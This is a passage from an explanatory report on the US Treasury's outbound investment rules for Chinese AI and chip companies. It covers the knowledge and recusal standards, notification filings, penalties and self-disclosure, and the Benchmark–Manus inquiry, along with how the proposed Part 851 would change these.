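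The other qualification concerns facts the investor learns after the deal. Under section 850.403, an investor who gains actual knowledge of a fact that would have made the deal notifiable or prohibited, had the investor known it at the time, must notify Treasury within 30 days of gaining that knowledge. Reason to know does not start the 30-day period if the investor made a proper inquiry before the deal.

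Suppose the games company had a secret chip-design team when the American invested, and a director mentions it two years later. The American must report it. If the company hired its first chip designer only after the deal, and nobody had foreseen this, the American has nothing to report about the original investment. But any new purchase of shares, or conversion of a note into shares, would need a new inquiry.

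### Americans who direct other people's deals

Part 850 also restricts US persons who make decisions for foreign companies. Under section 850.303, a US person may not "knowingly direct" a deal by a foreign company that they know would be prohibited for a US person. In Example 2.8, a US person is a corporate officer who sits on a foreign company's investment committee. The committee considers buying shares in a private Chinese company that develops a quantum computer. The officer joins the discussion and votes in favor, knowing that a US person could not make the purchase. This violates the rule because the officer had authority over the decision and used it.

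The same three forms of knowledge apply to the officer, who therefore cannot simply leave the research to colleagues. FAQ VI.2 requires the officer to consider any red flags in the company's research and to judge whether it was good enough.

An American who has this authority can avoid liability by recusal. US Treasury (2024) lists what the person must stay out of:

- formal approval and decision-making, including making a recommendation
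- reviewing, editing, commenting on, approving or signing the transaction documents
- negotiating with the target or another party to the deal

An American can still recuse after negotiations have begun. Under FAQ VI.3, a person who discovers that the deal would be prohibited and stops at once, before the fund approves it, is not liable even if the fund goes ahead. Recusing is safer than voting against the deal, because FAQ VI.1, on advisory boards that can approve a fund's transactions, describes an American member as liable for a deal the board approves unless the member recuses. The regulation itself only forbids using authority to "direct, order, decide upon, or approve" a deal, and a vote against does none of those things.

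Accountants and lawyers are usually outside the prohibition because they advise and do not decide. An American accountant may examine a target's finances on management's instructions (Example 2.9), and an American lawyer may advise on a deal's tax effects (Example 7.1). Treasury also permits legal and compliance advice on the outbound rule itself while the company is deciding. Neither example covers a general counsel who also votes on investments. That person could presumably give legal advice but not vote, and would have trouble recusing themselves if they also reviewed the contract, since contract review is on the list of things to avoid.

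US parent companies cannot avoid responsibility in a similar way, because the rule requires them to act. To judge whether a parent took "all reasonable steps" to stop a subsidiary's prohibited deal, the US Treasury considers compliance agreements, the parent's use of its voting and governance rights, regular training and reporting, written internal controls, and audits (FAQ V.1). It also considers whether the parent gave these measures enough resources to work.

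### Uncertainty and the missing list

The main objection to the knowledge standard is that it makes private investors reach a legal conclusion from incomplete facts and then defend it to the government. Bloomberg Law's *Outbound Investment Rule Embraces New National Security Paradigm* notes that the "high probability" branch requires companies to make subjective judgments about risk. Treasury has not attached a percentage to "high", so two careful investors could disagree about the same startup.

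A public list of covered companies would remove some of this doubt, but Treasury wrote in FAQ I.10 that it did not intend to publish one "at this time". It expects investors to do the research and believes a reasonable process should be enough to comply. Treasury also says it changed the knowledge standard, among other parts of the rule, between the 2024 draft and the final version, partly in response to requests for clarity.

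Treasury's position is easier to defend for AI than for chip factories. A startup can cross a compute threshold in days, so a list of AI developers would soon be out of date. Factories that make advanced memory chips are large, expensive and slow to build, so Treasury could name the main ones with little risk of error. The existing blacklists are no substitute for such a list, because a company that isn't on them may still be covered.

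The COINS Act allows Treasury to publish a non-exhaustive list of covered foreign persons. The list would help investors avoid the companies on it, but it would also make it almost impossible for investors to claim they didn't know those companies were covered. Investors would still have to research companies that aren't on the list.

The advisory opinions the Act requires could help with the harder cases, but Skadden expects the procedure to be narrow (*US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*, 2026). Funding may be one constraint. Congress authorized up to $150 million for the program, while Treasury was requesting less than $10 million at the time, with authority to hire seven civilians.

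### What Part 851 would change

The October 2026 draft would greatly change the facts an investor must know, though WilmerHale does not list a new definition of knowledge among the draft's main changes. Under the proposed ban on AI investment, an investor would need to know only whether the company develops AI, which the company's website will often reveal, so fewer investors could credibly claim that they had no reason to know.

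The draft would make a company's ties to China harder for investors to check. Rhodium Group reports that it would cover companies under the "control or direction" of a Chinese person, including control by contract. It would also take into account where a company does most of its business, regardless of where it is headquartered. Ownership records alone would not be enough to establish either point. Investors would also have more blacklists to consult, including a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies, and would have to check a target's affiliates and subsidiaries against them.

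Rhodium Group reports that the draft would also require American executives at foreign companies to notify Treasury personally of any notifiable deal they knowingly direct, and expects this to complicate recusal. Under FAQ VI.4, the current prohibition on directing deals does not cover notifiable ones, and an American who directs one does not have to file anything.

A German company with an American director might want to buy a stake in a Chinese maker of older chips. Today the director can vote for the purchase and file nothing. Under the draft, the director would have to report the company's deal to the US government or take no part in a lawful decision. Some foreign companies might find it simpler to keep Americans off their investment committees.

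## The notification portal, enforcement and the record so far

An investor who decides that a deal is notifiable reports it to Treasury through a website called the Outbound Notification System. The investor has to describe the deal in detail and normally receives only an acknowledgment of receipt.

### Filing a notification

Suppose an American venture fund and an American individual each buy shares in a Chinese startup on 1 September, alongside a Singaporean fund with no American ties. The startup's largest model took 3×10²³ operations to train, so the American purchases are notifiable. Both American investors must file by 1 October, 30 calendar days after the deal closes. They can't file jointly, because the U.S. Treasury requires a separate notification from each US person (FAQ IX.1). The startup and the Singaporean fund don't have to file.

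Under section 850.404, which CustomsMobile reproduces in *Procedures for notifications*, no other communication counts as a notification, so an investor who explains the whole deal to a Treasury official by email has still not filed one.

Treasury publishes blank copies of its forms. On the Treasury Department's *Blank Notification Template for § 850.401 Undertaking a Notifiable Transaction*, the fund would have to describe:

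- itself and its parent companies
- the deal, including its commercial rationale, its value and how the fund calculated it, the fund's stake before and after, any board seats, and any option to invest more
- the startup, including its parent companies, the name of every officer and director, and the reason it is a covered foreign person
- the startup's technology, with the known uses and users

For AI, the investor ticks boxes that correspond to the tests in the regulation. The form has a box for systems above 10²³ operations but no field for the actual number. A system barely over that threshold and one just short of 10²⁵ therefore look the same unless the investor gives the figure in a description box. The form also has boxes for prohibited activities, presumably because Treasury uses the same list for investors who discover after a deal that it was prohibited.

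Someone with authority to sign for the fund must certify that the information is accurate, including anything the startup supplied, such as its compute figure. If the fund can't obtain some of the information, it can say so, but it must supply the missing facts within 30 days of getting them. It must also correct any material error within 30 days of learning of it.

Treasury's acknowledgment of the notification is not an approval. Treasury may then send questions or ask for documents, and the fund has to answer. Otherwise, the fund should not expect to hear about the notification's status after the acknowledgment (FAQ I.14).

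### Asking for an exemption

An investor who wants to make a prohibited deal can ask the Treasury Secretary for a national interest exemption. The Treasury Department's *Considerations and Guidelines Related to a Request for Determination* lists four considerations: the deal's effect on critical American supply chains or infrastructure, production needs for national defense, American technological leadership, and the effect on national security of prohibiting the deal. An American manufacturer might have a case if it wanted a stake in the only plant that makes a chip its military customers need. A venture fund's expectation of a high return would be a weak argument, though applicants may mention the financial effect on the US economy.

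An investor applies for an exemption by emailing Treasury a letter and supporting documents. These contain much the same information as a notification and describe any measures that would reduce the security risk. Treasury advises applying as far ahead of the deal as possible but sets no deadline for its decision. Only the Secretary or a designee can grant an exemption, and must do so by written notice. An exempt investor remains subject to the rules against false statements and evasion.

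### Penalties and self-disclosure

For most deals, the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction. A fixed sum applies instead if it is larger. Treasury gave that sum as $368,136 in FAQ I.11 and raised it to $377,700 in its *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025), so it now applies only to deals worth less than $188,850. Treasury listed the new figure as effective through 14 January 2026, but its program page still showed no later adjustment in late November.

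The maximum penalty is the same for failing to report a permitted deal as for making a prohibited one. An investor who forgot to report a $10 million purchase could in theory owe $20 million, though Treasury would probably ask for much less if the mistake was innocent. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) lists six groups of factors that may raise or lower a penalty.

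| Factor | What Treasury considers |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Whether the penalty would hold the investor to account and encourage compliance |
| Harm | How far the conduct damaged or threatened national security |
| Negligence and intent | Whether the investor was careless or acted deliberately; any concealment; the seniority of those who knew or should have known |
| Timing | How long the investor knew, or had reason to know, before Treasury found out |
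| Response | Self-disclosure, cooperation, an internal review, and steps to undo the effects |
| Sophistication and record | Resources for compliance, policies and training, company culture, and other authorities' experience of the investor |

Treasury does not assign weights to these factors, and some could count for or against an investor. A large legal department, for example, is evidence that an investor takes the rules seriously, but it also makes a basic mistake harder to excuse.

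Treasury "strongly encourages" investors to disclose possible violations themselves, but it will generally give no credit for a disclosure if someone else has already told the government. Anyone, including rivals and former employees, can use Treasury's tip line, so an investor who finds a mistake has good reason to disclose it quickly. An investor who needs time to investigate can send a short initial disclosure and add the details later. An employee's report made without senior management's authorization doesn't count as the company's own disclosure.

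A disclosure that the rule already requires does not count as voluntary. An investor who learns after a deal that the target was covered must file a notice within 30 days. If the investor did not make a proper inquiry before the deal, it may have to report its own violation without getting credit for voluntary disclosure, though Treasury could still take its cooperation into account. An investor who did make a proper inquiry has probably not violated the rule, so it needs no credit.

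Treasury can void a prohibited deal or force the investor to sell, in addition to imposing penalties, and it can refer possible crimes to the Justice Department. Forced divestment can remove an American owner, but it can't take back management advice or introductions that the Chinese company has already received. Treasury created the program largely because of these intangible benefits, so divestment is a weak remedy unless it comes early.

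### About 100 notifications

In October 2026, the U.S. Treasury reported that it had received about 100 notifications over roughly 21 months, or around five a month. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs, and concerned semiconductors and AI. None concerned quantum technology, as expected, because the rule prohibits all the quantum deals it covers.

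There were probably fewer than 100 separate investments. The startup purchase described above would produce two notifications, one from each American investor. If the fund had bought convertible debt and later exchanged it for shares, there would be three. Some investors may also have reported deals that the rule didn't cover, to be safe.

A low count of notifications could mean that the rule is working or that investors are ignoring it. American investors may have abandoned deals because of the rule, and those deals would not appear in the portal even though they may be the rule's largest effect. Others may have switched to publicly traded shares, which are exempt. Some may have misjudged a target's training compute and concluded they had nothing to report, and a few may have known about the requirement and not filed. Investment in Chinese technology also depends on prices, politics and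 Chinese policy, so even a sharp fall in investment would not show what the rule had achieved.

Treasury said it had been "closely monitoring" unreported or potentially prohibited investments. It did not say how many it had found, which makes compliance hard to judge. For example, 100 notifications would suggest good compliance if a thorough search had found only three unreported deals, but very poor compliance if it had found 200. A breakdown of the notifications by sector and value would also be useful.

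Treasury does not appear to have announced any penalty or exemption under the program, and its program page lists none. There may be undisclosed exemptions, because Treasury grants them by written notice and its guidelines don't provide for publication. Investigations can also take years. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, told Wiseman and Tang that he expected the eventual changes to be "more enforcement-minded".

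### Benchmark's investment in Manus

The best-known inquiry under the rule concerns Manus, an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as research and building websites. In 2025 the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company behind it. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) cited two people familiar with the matter when it reported in May that Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the new restrictions covered the deal. Benchmark had not notified Treasury of the investment, and both declined to comment.

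The inquiry followed public criticism from other technology investors. Republican senators also objected and suggested that Congress should act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark’s Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025).

Semafor's sources said that several law firms had advised Benchmark that it did not need to report the deal. The lawyers reasoned that Manus was a "wrapper", a product built on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and models from Alibaba, and that it only fine-tuned some of them. They also reasoned that Manus was not technically Chinese, because its parent, Butterfly Effect, was a Cayman Islands company with employees in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China.

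The wrapper argument is weaker than it appears, because an agent can be an AI system even if its maker didn't train the models inside it, and designing a system counts as developing one. The exclusion for internal fine-tuning would not apply either, since Manus sold a product. Semafor noted that Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had claimed "emergent capabilities" for the agent, which suggests the company was adding something of its own.

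But the system must also meet one of the tests for use or training compute, and nothing in Semafor's report suggests a sensitive use. The deal's status may depend on whether Claude's training compute counts toward Manus's total under FAQ IV.1. Anthropic does not publish that figure, but it is almost certainly above 10²³, since training DeepSeek's V3 took about 33 times that much. If Claude counts as a component, the investment was at least notifiable, and it was prohibited if the total exceeded 10²⁵.

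Benchmark's lawyers could reasonably reply that Treasury's answer refers to a combination of "smaller, pre-trained AI models", which sounds more like merging several models into one than sending requests to a model on another company's servers. If only Manus's own fine-tuning counts, the total could be far below the threshold. Treasury has not addressed this in the FAQs, although a great many AI startups build products that send requests to other companies' models.

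The Cayman argument is also incomplete. A company incorporated elsewhere is still Chinese under Part 850 if it has its headquarters or principal place of business in China, or if Chinese persons hold at least half of its equity, voting rights or board votes. In one of Treasury's examples (2.2), a foreign company qualifies because six of its ten directors are Chinese citizens without US citizenship or permanent residence. Applying these tests to Butterfly Effect requires knowing who owned it, who sat on its board and where its executives worked when Benchmark invested, and Semafor did not report those facts. Semafor did report that Manus kept its data on Western companies' servers outside China, but server location is not one of the tests.

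Neither Treasury nor Benchmark appears to have announced how the inquiry ended. Rhodium Group wrote in 2026 that Treasury had "struggled" to justify the review after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore. It cites a Semafor article that describes the inquiry but doesn't mention Treasury having trouble justifying it, so the claim is probably Rhodium Group's interpretation.

Meta closed its $2 billion purchase of Manus in December 2025, and on 27 April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission ordered the companies to undo it on national security grounds, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reported that the Chinese authorities had barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji, from leaving the country since March. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*,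 calls the order probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under investment review rules that took effect in 2021.

The order makes it harder to describe Manus as only loosely tied to China. But it does not settle whether Benchmark had to notify Treasury, because Chinese officials were applying Chinese law and Part 850 has its own tests.

### How the draft would treat a similar company

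Proposed Part 851 would make both of Benchmark's reported arguments harder to use. It has no compute threshold, so an investor could no longer avoid the ban by showing that a Chinese startup had trained only a small part of its agent.

The Cayman argument would be weaker under the draft because, as Rhodium Group reports, its wider test of control includes any power to direct a company's management. Suppose a Chinese founder owns 30 percent of a Cayman company and has a contractual right to appoint its chief executive and approve its budget. If other Chinese persons hold few shares and board votes, and the business is outside China, the company is probably not Chinese under Part 850, but the founder's contractual powers could make it Chinese under Part 851.

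Part 850 already covers a foreign company that a Chinese ministry controls, even if the ministry owns no shares. The draft would extend this coverage to companies that private Chinese persons control in the same way. An investor would have to read shareholder agreements and side contracts, which the startup may not want to share early in a negotiation.

Under the wider test of principal place of business, a startup that moved its head office to Singapore but left most of its engineers in Beijing could still count as Chinese. The result is less clear if the engineers are in Beijing but the sales staff, servers and most customers are elsewhere. Engineering seems the most sensible measure for a young AI company because its engineers create the technology, but a company with large sales abroad could argue otherwise.

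Rhodium Group thinks Treasury probably wants to prevent another case like Manus. That is plausible, but the tests would also cover many Chinese biotechnology companies registered in the Cayman Islands. They could also affect founders who really have left China, since a Singapore startup with no business in China might fall under the rule simply because a Chinese citizen controls it.

### Advisory opinions

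Benchmark reportedly relied on private lawyers and heard from Treasury only after investing. Investors can write to Treasury with general questions, and Treasury says many parties and their lawyers have been in contact with it. For answers about a particular deal, however, investors will have to wait for the advisory process that the COINS Act requires. Treasury could give those answers confidentially or publish anonymized guidance.

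The confidential route would be more useful to an investor with a deal to close. Before it committed $75 million, Benchmark could have asked whether Claude counted toward Manus's training compute. Anonymized guidance would help more investors, since anyone backing a company that builds on rented models could read the answer. It would also reduce the advantage of large firms that can pay several sets of lawyers.

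An investor might still hesitate to ask for an opinion. After an unfavorable answer, the investor would find it very hard to claim that it had no reason to know the deal was covered. Asking would also alert Treasury to the deal. A favorable answer would be only as reliable as the facts behind it, so the investor would still have to find out what the startup had built and who controlled it.

Semafor argued that Treasury should have vetted the Manus investment, but warned that even a day's delay can derail a venture deal. An opinion that took two months would be of little use to a fund competing to join a funding round, though it could still help a company planning a factory or a joint venture.
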